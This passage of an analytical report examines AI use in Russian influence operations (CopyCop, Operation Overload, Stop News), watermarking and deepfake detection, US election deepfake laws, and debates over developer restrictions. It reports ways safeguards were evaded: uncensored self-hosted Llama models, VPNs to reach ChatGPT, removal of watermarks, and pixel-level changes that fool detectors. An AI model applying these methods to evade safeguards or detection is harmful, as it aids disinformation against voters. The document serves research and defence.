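The documents and the sanctions notice establish that the operators built their own AI server. They don't identify the model. For that, Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) relies on several clues:

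- In January 2025 Dougan told a meeting in Moscow that he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles on which to train Western models, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama.
- In March 2025 a website linked to him had a login page for Open WebUI, a program that people often use to chat with models on their own servers.
- In a French television interview, he showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. He also said he did not depend on commercial AI services.
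- An article from February 2025 included a stray note in which the model gave January 2023 as the end of its training data.

Together, these pieces of evidence make a strong case that CopyCop uses its own models, though each is weaker alone. Dougan has a reason to boast of his independence from Western technology, and Open WebUI can also connect to commercial services. The stray note proves that a model wrote the article, but not where the model ran.

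The evidence for a specific model is even weaker. Recorded Future suggests two altered copies of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as candidates, mainly because they fit Dougan's description and are popular. The training data for that version of Llama ends in March 2023, two months later than the date in the note. Models often give this date incorrectly, so the mismatch doesn't rule Llama out, but the date isn't evidence for either copy. Meta's license prohibits using Llama for disinformation, so if Recorded Future is right, the license didn't prevent this use.

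It is also unclear how far AI developers' restrictions caused the move. "Difficulty accessing" AI systems could mean that a company closed the accounts, or that there was a problem with payment or with access from Russia. The U.S. Treasury says instead that the operators wanted to avoid foreign web hosts that would block them. One of the network's domains had been blocked that spring. Clint Watts, who heads Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told the Post that producing more in-house made Dougan less likely to be detected or cut off. The operators most likely wanted protection from both AI developers and web hosts.

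This is one of the best-documented cases of substitution in political content. The operators needed money, a new machine and technical work to make the switch. Recorded Future also believes the altered model works less well, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. Some articles contained traces of failed attempts to get the model to format its output correctly.

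But similar mistakes were common when the network used OpenAI's models, and the 90 articles with stray instructions date from that period. The later errors therefore show that nobody was proofreading, and are only weak evidence that the private model was worse than OpenAI's.

### How many people CopyCop reached

NewsGuard's count of views is the main evidence on CopyCop's reach during the 2024 US campaign. Counting from September 2023, the total was 37.7 million in May 2024 and 64 million by October. The network averaged about 4.7 million views a month before May and 5.3 million a month afterward, an increase of just over a tenth. The Post described the growth after the new server started as dramatic, but that description relied on the cumulative totals.

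A single video could account for that increase. In October, a video falsely accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, of abuse drew nearly 5 million views on X in less than a day. Researchers thought Dougan's network was probably behind it, though it is unclear whether NewsGuard's total included it. The server may have produced far more articles, but the audience did not grow in proportion.

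Part of the reason is that the AI-written articles mostly served to make a fake newspaper look real, so that readers would trust the occasional invented story beside them. People wrote the invented stories, and those were the ones that spread. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought a former home of King Charles, and a single post about it got more than 250,000 views in 24 hours. By contrast, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the AI-generated content had received little attention on social media.

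The network's growth in websites doesn't show what the server contributed. The operators registered 120 new sites between May 10 and 12, 2024, before the server began operating that summer. The registrations started the day after Recorded Future published its first report on the operators, so they may have been a response to exposure.

CopyCop grew again in 2025. By September, Recorded Future had counted at least 300 new sites that year, including 141 that posed as French outlets, and the network had begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Using a private model for translation meant the operators did not need to hire writers in each language. Yet of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried one of the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news that few people seem to have shared.

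Dougan has said that he also wants to influence AI models, which learn from web pages and search them for answers, so an article that no person reads could still serve his purpose. In NPR's test in August 2026, popular chatbots mostly pushed back on foreign propaganda, which is mildly reassuring.

CopyCop has still been more successful than most such networks. Researchers often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to six, for content that prompts a policy response or a call for violence. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories regularly reach three or four and have reached five. Its successes include deepfakes, such as an August 2024 recording in which Barack Obama seemed to imply that Democrats had ordered an attempt to kill Donald Trump. Neither Recorded Future nor the Post identified the tool that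 made it, so it is unknown whether a developer could have refused to generate it.

### Operation Overload and the Flux images

Operation Overload is a separate pro-Russian campaign that impersonates news organizations and real people. Researchers from CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a British nonprofit, found 230 different pieces of its content from July 2023 to June 2024 and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025. Most of the 587 were made with AI. Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes the second period as eight months, which would mean output rose from about 19 pieces a month to about 73.

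The researchers attributed the rise to free, widely available AI tools. AI probably helped by making it easy to tell one story in several formats and languages. But the campaign may also have had more money or staff, and the researchers, who were on their third report, may have become better at finding its work.

The researchers identified only one of the tools the campaign used, the image generator Flux. SightEngine, a program that detects AI images, gave a 99% likelihood that several of the campaign's pictures came from Flux. Some of these supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. The researchers then used Flux to make pictures in much the same style, which supports the match.

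None of this establishes whether the operators ran Flux on their own computer or used a website. The images had no metadata. Black Forest Labs attaches provenance metadata on its hosted services, so its absence could mean the operators used a private copy, but social media platforms also often strip metadata from uploaded files, and anyone can remove it on purpose. Other companies also host Flux models and may not add the same metadata. Particle.news lists seven such hosts for the newer FLUX.2 [dev].

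Aleksandra Atanasova, a researcher at Reset Tech, told Gilbert that the campaign appeared to use only voice and image generators that anyone could access, not custom tools. That makes it more likely that the operators used Flux through a website, but they could also have downloaded its weights, which were available to anyone. A website's owner could have refused their requests or kept a record of them, but no company could have done so if the operators ran their own copy.

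Better filters might not have stopped these pictures. Black Forest Labs says it filters content including hate and violence on its hosted services, but its list does not mention elections. Image generators have also often allowed requests like a riot scene without a famous person.

Likeness blocks have a similar weakness, as the campaign's cloned voices show. One video from February 2025 combined real footage of Isabelle Bourdon, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier, with a synthetic voice that urged Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party Alternative for Germany. A list of protected politicians would not include her. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* reports that the campaign used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. A company would therefore have to check for consent, as ElevenLabs now does for some clones, instead of adding names to a list.

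Estimates of the campaign's effect vary. In May 2025, just 13 TikTok accounts drew 3 million views before the platform limited their reach. But *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, describes the campaign's influence as underwhelming. The operators also emailed their own fakes to more than 240 newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, hoping that a published correction would spread the story. They did not use AI to write the emails.

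### Stop News and developers' threat reports

Much of what outsiders know about operations that use hosted models comes from threat reports in which developers describe the misuse they have found and the accounts they have closed. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back after OpenAI had exposed it the year before. The operation ran websites and social media accounts for audiences in Africa and Britain, and seemed to be run by a marketing company that also produced ordinary advertising.

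The operators used ChatGPT to turn long Russian texts into scripts for short news videos and then translate them into French. The videos showed an AI-generated newsreader, which OpenAI's models do not appear to have made. In the most elaborate cases, the operators also had ChatGPT write prompts for each scene, apparently to enter into another company's video generator. OpenAI could match these prompts to the published videos but could not identify the generator, which might have been a hosted tool or an open-weight model.

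Stop News therefore divided its work among different tools. A refusal by the video tool would not have affected the scripts, and OpenAI's ban did not affect the newsreader. The operators returned after the 2024 ban, but made far fewer images. The French agency VIGINUM noticed the same drop after OpenAI and Meta published reports on the operation. Exposure may have made the operators more cautious, or they may have found the images weren't worth the effort.

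Few people saw the results. The main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. The most popular video on the associated YouTube and TikTok channels got 63,300 views, and the least popular got 87. In 2024, OpenAI had rated the operation at three on the Breakout Scale, partly because the operators seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites. Later research suggested that they had exploited technical flaws to put their content on those sites, so OpenAI lowered the rating to two.

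A newer case shows that an operation may depend little on a hosted model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that operators in Russia, where OpenAI does not offer its services, used virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide their location. They had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and favored Russia. OpenAI's models did not write the institute's articles. The operators had copied 34 of a sample of 36 from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name.

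Closing the accounts removed a convenient way to write posts but left the website and its ranking in place. The investigation was more valuable because OpenAI traced some AI-generated posts to the institute and a dozen Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. If the operators had written the posts with a model on their own computer, OpenAI would have had no accounts to start from.

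This gives operators a reason to leave hosted models even if those models never refuse. It also means a developer that bans an account immediately may learn less than one that watches it first, though waiting lets the operation continue.

Threat reports are limited as evidence. A developer sees only what people do with its own models, chooses which cases to publish, and has an interest in showing that it catches offenders before they do much harm. The reported effects are usually small. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026), for example, describes an operation against American data centers and tariffs as achieving almost nothing. Most operations may fail, but the reports would also show small effects if the successful ones had escaped notice.

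### What the known cases cannot show

The three main investigations provide very different evidence about private models.

| Operation | Text | Images, audio or video | Was a model running privately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | OpenAI's models, then probably Llama 3 | Unidentified | Very likely, for text |
| Operation Overload | Unidentified | Flux for some images; unidentified voice tools | Unknown |
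| Stop News | ChatGPT | Some images from OpenAI; video from unidentified tools | Unknown |

Of the three cases, only CopyCop provides good evidence of a private model, but the known cases probably understate how common private models are. Investigators found CopyCop's model largely because of its careless operators, who published articles containing the model's stray notes, left a login page on a public website and let a television crew film their code. Intelligence officers also obtained the operators' documents. A group that proofread its articles and avoided interviews could run the same model for years without anyone noticing.

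Influence operations that use hosted models are much more likely to come to light than those that use open-weight models, because providers of hosted models keep logs, look for abuse and publish what they find. Counting published cases by type of model would therefore mostly measure how easy it is to detect the use of each type.

People whom the restrictions deterred would not appear in any of these investigations. Examples include someone who asked a chatbot for 50 fake letters from Ohio voters, got a refusal and gave up, or a group that considered building a server and decided that it cost too much. CopyCop had funding from a military intelligence agency, so its success in replacing Western AI is weak evidence of what a county party volunteer would do after a refusal.

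Even with CopyCop, it is hard to isolate the effect of losing access to hosted AI. Within a few months, researchers exposed the network, it lost a domain, it had trouble with AI services, the GRU paid for a server and the US election drew closer. Any of these could have changed how much it published and how many people saw it.

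## Watermarks, detection and election law

Developers can't refuse or ban someone who makes a fake on their own computer, but other people can still check the finished file, label it or sue over it. Watermarks rarely help with such files, because the user can leave them out. Detection software doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but in a November 2026 test on political video, every previously published detector missed most of the fakes. Election laws mostly apply to whoever distributes a fake, regardless of which tool made it. More than 30 US states have passed such laws, and federal judges have ruled against those of California, Hawaii and Montana on free-speech grounds.

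### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

C2PA is a standard for signed metadata, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a tool that follows the standard makes a picture, it attaches a short record of where the picture came from. It also computes a hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key belonging to the company that makes the tool. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the company signed the record and that the picture hasn't changed since. The record can be lost because it is stored beside the picture in the file. A screenshot copies only the visible image, without the record, and many platforms discard metadata from uploaded files.

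Google's SynthID watermark is a pattern of pixel changes too small to see, which a matching program can later recognize. Because the pattern is part of the image itself, it can survive a screenshot or re-encoding (saving the file again with slightly different pixel values). But it holds less information than metadata, so a company that wants to record how someone edited a picture needs both.

OpenAI already attached C2PA metadata to its images, and in 2026 it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its interface for software developers. It also previewed a public website that checks images for both, though the site recognizes only OpenAI's SynthID marks. Google's Gemini chatbot can check for Google's marks, which is probably how it identified Governor Greg Abbott's picture of James Talarico as a woman as made with Google's AI. A journalist with a picture of unknown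 origin may have to try several companies' checkers.

Very little of what people make with open-weight models carries a watermark, because the user can usually delete the step that adds it. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) cites an open image generator whose watermark a user can remove by editing one line of code.

A missing mark doesn't show whether a picture is real or AI-generated. An unmarked picture could be a genuine photograph, the output of an open-weight model or of a hosted tool whose company adds no marks, or a screenshot of a picture that once had signed metadata. Treating unmarked pictures as real would be a particularly bad mistake, because people who want to hide their use of AI have the most reason to choose a tool that leaves no mark.

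Finding a watermark is much better evidence, but it shows only that a particular tool made or edited the file. Someone could run a real, embarrassing photograph through an AI editor, change almost nothing, and point to the watermark as proof that the photograph is fake.

Campaigns can also digitally sign their genuine recordings, and Microsoft has offered them a tool for this. A signature is evidence that a speech is real, whatever software forgers use. But signing doesn't help verify recordings that a politician would prefer to keep private. For example, no campaign would have signed the footage of Barack Obama's remarks to Russia's president near a live microphone.

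### Detecting fakes without a mark

A detector looks for traces that AI generation leaves in the content itself, so it can in principle recognize output from any model. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested how well this works for political video from open-weight models. They gave the same 1,350 prompts to eight open video generators, which produced 10,800 clips of politicians in activities such as giving speeches, debating and answering reporters. They used invented politicians so that they could share the clips with other researchers. For comparison, they collected 2,632 real clips from sources including the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin.

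They set each detector to flag 5% of the real clips, then counted how many fakes it caught. They also changed clips slightly to try to mislead the detectors. The changes in the table shift a pixel's brightness by at most two steps on a 256-step scale, which is hard for a person to see.

| Detector | Unaltered fakes caught | Altered fakes caught | Altered real clips flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
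| CLIP probe (judges single frames) | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| STREAM (reads the compressed video data) | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| MV-MobileNet (reads motion data) | 9% | At most 4% | 49% |
| Most accurate earlier detector built to resist such changes | 39% | At most 29% | 30% |
| Tau-Anchor (the researchers' own) | 78% | 67% | 14% |

The earlier detectors were trained on general video rather than political footage. STREAM caught 93% of the fakes in one of the general collections but only 31% of the political fakes. The detectors also raised too many false alarms when the researchers kept the settings chosen in training, as a real user would. Six of them should have flagged 5% of real clips but flagged between 10.6% and 15.1%. For State Department footage, the rate reached 25.9%.

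Tau-Anchor did far better, including on four generators it had not been trained on, but the same researchers built both the detector and the test, CivicBench. On that test, Tau-Anchor gave a random fake a higher score than a random real clip 94% of the time. When the researchers tried it on another team's collection of 71 real official statements and 213 fakes, that fell to about 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The earlier detectors scored 46% or lower on that collection.

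#### Why most flagged videos can be real

Suppose a platform uses Tau-Anchor to check 10,000 political videos, of which 100 are fake. At the rates in the CivicBench test, the detector would catch 78 of the fakes and wrongly flag 495 (5%) of the 9,900 real videos. Only about 14% of the 573 flagged videos would be fake, so if the platform removed them all, it would take down about six real videos for every fake.

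The detector in this example is somewhat useful, since a flagged video is about 14 times as likely to be fake as a random one. But fakes are so rare that even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. A clean result adds almost no information, because 99% of the videos were real to begin with and 99.8% of those that pass the check are real.

The same detector would be much more useful to a fact-checker whose readers send in only suspicious videos. If half of the 10,000 were fake, it would flag 3,895 fakes and 250 real videos, so 94% of its flags would be correct. To judge how far to trust a flag, a user therefore needs to know roughly how common fakes are among the videos being checked, as well as how accurate the detector is.

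#### Deliberate changes to a video

The calculation assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the detector. When the fakes were altered by one brightness step per pixel, the six earlier detectors not built to resist attacks caught at most 4.5% of them. In the example above, a platform using the best of these detectors at the same false-alarm rate would catch four or five fakes and raise nearly 500 false alarms.

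Cakiroglu and colleagues use "framing" to mean altering a real clip so that a detector flags it as AI-generated. Changing the brightness by one step was enough to make four of the six detectors flag nearly every real clip. This could increase the liar's dividend, the benefit people get from dismissing real evidence as fake. In 2025, Donald Trump called a video of the White House AI-generated after his staff had said it was real. A politician making such a claim could circulate a framed copy of the video with a detector's verdict that it is fake.

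Most of the attacks assumed that the attacker had a complete copy of the detector, which is realistic when its code is public but less so when a platform keeps the detector secret. One method needed only the detector's scores, collected with up to 1,000 queries, so a public website that shows a score for each upload could also be vulnerable. Uploading a video undoes some of the changes. In the test, 74% of the successful disguises against STREAM and 84% of those against Tau-Anchor survived ordinary re-encoding. Fewer survived when the video was shrunk to a low resolution.

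The test's fake clips are all entirely synthetic, so it also leaves out a common kind of fake that mixes real and synthetic material. Operation Overload's video of the lecturer Isabelle Bourdon, for example, combined real footage with a cloned voice. A detector that examines only the picture would have no synthetic imagery to detect in the real footage.

### State laws on election deepfakes

Laws can apply to a fake even if nobody can tell which tool made it. In April 2025, 23 states had laws on AI in elections, according to a presentation by Kuckuk (2025) for a national association of state legislatures. By July 2026 there were 31, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the several forms these laws take.

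| Type of law | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Requires a label on AI-made or deceptive content | Mississippi, New Mexico |
| Disclosure with metadata | Also requires a label in the file's metadata | Colorado, Washington |
| Prohibition | Bans deceptive deepfakes, even with a label | Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon, Texas |
| Right to one's likeness | Lets a person sue over an unauthorized AI depiction | Montana, Virginia |

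Disclosure is the most common legal requirement for AI-generated political content, though legislators chose it without much evidence that labels help. Kuckuk told Vermont's legislature that research was unclear on whether labels work, and in an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labeling AI-written policy messages did not make them less persuasive.

Many of the laws apply only close to an election, usually within 90 days, though Texas uses 30. On March 11, nearly eight months before the November election, Senate Republicans released their deepfake of Talarico reciting his old posts, so the Texas ban did not cover it at that point. A short window limits speech less and covers the period when a victim has the least time to respond, but it leaves a campaign free to spend months building a false impression of an opponent.

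Colorado requires a deepfake's metadata to name the tool that made it and the date and time of its creation. If campaigns complied, researchers could learn which companies' tools the campaigns use, at least for ads in that state. The information would also cover open-weight models, since the duty falls on the campaign. But metadata is easy to lose, and someone who is breaking the law anyway has no reason to fill it in honestly.

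States also differ in how much a distributor must know to be liable. The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) covers anyone "working in an official election capacity" who pays for or sponsors an election message that they knew or should have known was a deepfake. It applies whether the image came from a hosted service such as ChatGPT or a model run on a home computer. Other states require proof that the distributor intended to deceive, which is harder to establish. Most states let the depicted candidate sue, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

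Enforcement requires a defendant whom a court can reach. The people behind CopyCop are in Russia, so a state election law is unlikely to deter them. These laws are a more serious threat to domestic campaigns, although researchers found no clear evidence that candidates use less AI overall in states that have them.

### The California rulings

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, a conservative video maker known online as Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad. An AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls had labeled the video a parody, but Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and Elon Musk's X later brought their own challenges.

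California's AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive content, specifically realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's chances or falsely undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received one could sue. Judge John Mendez blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) gives his reasons.

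Mendez first found that the law treated speech differently according to its subject, viewpoint and speaker. It banned fakes that hurt a candidate but not equally false ones that helped the candidate. It also let candidates post labeled fakes of themselves, while other people faced stricter rules. Such a law must pass "strict scrutiny," which means it must serve a compelling public interest and restrict as little speech as possible.

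Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, and cited the fake Biden robocall as an example of the harm. California lost because it had not shown that less restrictive methods would fail. It could have relied on existing laws against defamation, for instance, or paid for public education about AI. He also pointed to fact-checking and counterspeech, in which people answer false speech with more speech. California's expert had argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for this to work.

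The law exempted satire only if it carried a label, although California said that the law spared satire. The required label was so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." He also found the law too vague, because whether a video harms a candidate depends on who watches it. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody that prompted the case.

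The ruling still leaves room for a narrower law. Mendez suggested that California could prohibit false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or false speech that actually interferes with voters. It could also limit the right to sue over a fake to the candidates it harmed. A law about voting procedures might cover a robocall that gives the wrong election date, but it would not cover a rival campaign's fake of Senator Jon Ossoff saying an invented line about farms.

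The other law, AB 2655, required large social media platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Mendez ruled that this conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. He said at the hearing that the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos." The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) did not decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their arguments by March 2026.

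Both rulings protect only the people and companies that sued. California could still try to enforce AB 2839 against someone else, though that person could make the same arguments and would have a good chance of winning.

A more modest California law, AB 2355, remained in force after the first ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). It requires political committees to state that an ad was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence," as quoted in WashU Law's *Political Media*. The law doesn't require a court to decide whether an ad is deceptive or whom it harms, but it doesn't cover fakes from ordinary users.

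### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a Hawaii law against recklessly distributing deceptive media that could harm a candidate or change how people vote. She found that the law discriminated by content and speaker, much as Mendez had found in California.

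The Montana case concerned printed mailers from Dan Bartel, a former state senator, with AI images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The day before the hearing in August, the state's election regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints against them. A federal judge still ruled in September that the law violates the First Amendment, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

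Courts have so far left Minnesota's law in force, although it is stricter than most. It makes sharing some election deepfakes a crime, even if they are labeled, when the person sharing them intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the law while a challenge by Kohls and a state legislator continued, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). The ruling therefore doesn't establish that the law is constitutional.

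X also challenged Minnesota's law under Section 230, the argument that succeeded in California. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that the judge rejected that claim because X had not shown it was likely to break the law. The law applies to people who knowingly distribute a deepfake to influence an election, and X said it was indifferent to why its users post. Minnesota's law therefore puts little pressure on platforms that merely host deepfakes.

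### Platforms' own labels

Google's and Meta's disclosure rules for political ads also cover output from open-weight models, but the rules rely on advertisers to report their own use of AI.

The evidence on compliance is indirect. The Wesleyan Media Project's count of AI ads and the study of candidates' posts on X both suggest that labels are rare, but neither measures how often advertisers break a platform's rule. Wesleyan's count includes television ads, and some of the online ads may have been too mild to need a label. The study of X looked at ordinary posts, many of which would not fall under a rule for paid ads. To measure compliance, researchers would need to sample ads on one platform, establish which ones its rule covers and count how many of those are labeled.

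### Duties on distributors and developers

The lawyer Matthew Shapanka wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that the United States still had no federal rules for AI in elections in September 2026. A Senate bill, S. 1213, would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates as part of federal election activity. OpenAI supports the bill and describes it as restricting distributors, not the companies that make the tools. The bill would probably face the same First Amendment objections as California's law, because courts would again have to decide which political speech is materially deceptive.

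Congress could also weaken the existing rules. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* warns that the Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress want to override state AI laws without replacing them with meaningful federal protections.

Brazil has gone much further in regulating distributors. For the 2024 municipal elections, its Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes meant to help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown had agreed. A candidate who broke the ban could be disqualified or removed from office. Other AI-made campaign content needed a label disclosing the use of AI and naming the technology. Under these rules, a Brazilian campaign could not have cloned its own candidate's voice to reach more voters, a service routinely sold in India that year.

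Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to make AI output machine-detectable and people who use the tools to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text, as Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains. The duty on developers has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Older systems had until December 2 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* notes.

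A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 sets out how companies can comply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), signatories should mark content in several layers, including digitally signed metadata. Using several layers addresses the problem that a screenshot removes metadata. The full duty is only days old, so it is too early to know how many companies comply with it.

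The EU's duty on developers also applies to those outside Europe that sell AI systems there, and the Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover Article 50. So the developer of an open-weight video generator may have to build in a mark before releasing it in the EU. The mark would help with users who don't modify the software, but anyone can still delete the marking step or keep using an older model without one.

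The duty to disclose deepfakes applies whether or not the mark survives. A political party that makes a deepfake on its own computer must label it even if the software adds no mark. However, the duty does not cover people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a supporter who makes a deepfake as a hobby may not have to disclose it under the Act.

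## Do developer restrictions reduce misuse? The arguments and a worked calculation

A restriction on a hosted model reduces misuse only if some of the people it blocks give up. Critics expect nearly everyone with bad intentions to switch to another tool, so that only honest users lose anything. Defenders expect most people to use the easiest tool and give up if it blocks them. Both are probably right about some users, so the effect depends on how many people switch, how many give up, and how much harm each group would do.

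### The futility argument

The futility argument is that restrictions on hosted models burden only honest users, because capable open-weight models exist and people with bad intentions can use them.

The first premise is mostly true. The best open models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains that such gaps don't last because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as developers spend more and more to train the best model. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner was writing about hacking and biological weapons, but the same applies to cloning a voice well enough to sound right over the phone, which gets no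 harder as the best models improve.

Delay can still be useful. Toner calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer," a period in which people know what is coming and can prepare. OpenAI gives much the same reason for its campaigning rules. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues recommend adaptation alongside limits on the spread of AI, because those limits become less feasible as more companies develop advanced models.

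US federal elections come every two years, though, and open models catch up in less than a year, so holding back a new ability can protect one election at most. That protection also has little long-term value unless people use the time to build other defenses. Legislators have passed many laws on election deepfakes, but detectors still miss a large share of political fakes.

The second premise is true of skilled users. A post on the blog Educated Guesswork concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated people is impractical, because they can use open models instead, and that guardrails on hosted models are only "modestly effective." Less skilled people can benefit from the experts' work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions trained to ignore safeguards.

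But many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Someone who has never run a model at home may also not know that altered versions exist. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. This barrier matters less for political content than for cyberattacks, because a small model is good enough to write a fake news article.

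#### Faking without AI

Some of the best evidence that restrictions are futile concerns the cost of making similar content without AI, rather than open models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For each of the other 39, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars.

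Some deceptive videos that year required almost no technology. In one, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a count of misinformation about the US election in which such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. They argue that attention is scarcer than misinformation, so a new fake mostly competes with other fakes for partisans looking for claims that fit what they already believe.

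If they are right, even a perfect block on every AI model would prevent little deception. The fake Biden robocall partly supports them. Steve Kramer's father paid $150 for the AI recording, and a human impersonator might not have cost much more. But an impersonator has to agree to the job and can later tell a reporter about it, as the magician who made the recording did. With today's tools, Kramer could have made the recording without anyone's help.

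The cost estimates are also per item. A few hundred dollars is affordable for a single video but not for each of 10,000 conversations with voters. Photoshop and voice actors are therefore good substitutes for AI in making a deepfake but poor ones in automated messaging, which OpenAI's campaigning rules restrict. A user blocked from automating messages would need another AI model.

#### Requests that look innocent

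A model often can't identify a user's intent. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which could be ordinary marketing or an attempt to steal a password. They conclude that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, where attackers use its output. For elections, that would include phone networks and social media platforms.

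A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that some safeguards belong outside the model but objects to ruling out safeguards in the model altogether. Where a safeguard belongs seems to depend on the request. It makes sense for a model to refuse to create a realistic video of a named senator taking a bribe, because the problem is clear from the prompt. The model can't detect misuse from a request for a friendly message about the polls, since the harm may come from sending it to the wrong people with the wrong date.

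#### What open models add

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the additional risk that a model creates beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
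3. Establish what defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. One of the six, on disinformation, lacked evidence of marginal risk, so it did not show whether open models add to the risk of disinformation. For sexual deepfakes, they concluded that open models do add considerable risk, because people share models adapted to specific victims. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on this paper, so it isn't independent support for their analysis of the 78 cases.

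A hosted model's refusal prevents less misuse if an open model can already do the task. But a developer that looks only at its own marginal effect can always point to someone else's model and conclude that its restrictions are pointless. If every developer reasons this way, none will restrict anything, even if together they could prevent a lot of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem with model releases, in which each release adds an acceptable amount of risk but the total becomes large.

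### The friction argument

The friction argument is that a small obstacle can prevent a lot of misuse, even if anyone could get around it, because most people use the easiest tool and have limited patience. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a harmful model from a hosting site is a significant barrier for many casual users, although determined ones can still find a copy. Tse and colleagues likewise expect optional filters to deter unsophisticated users of open models, even though anyone with the weights can turn them off. Both claims are expert judgments, and neither comes with a measurement of how many people give up.

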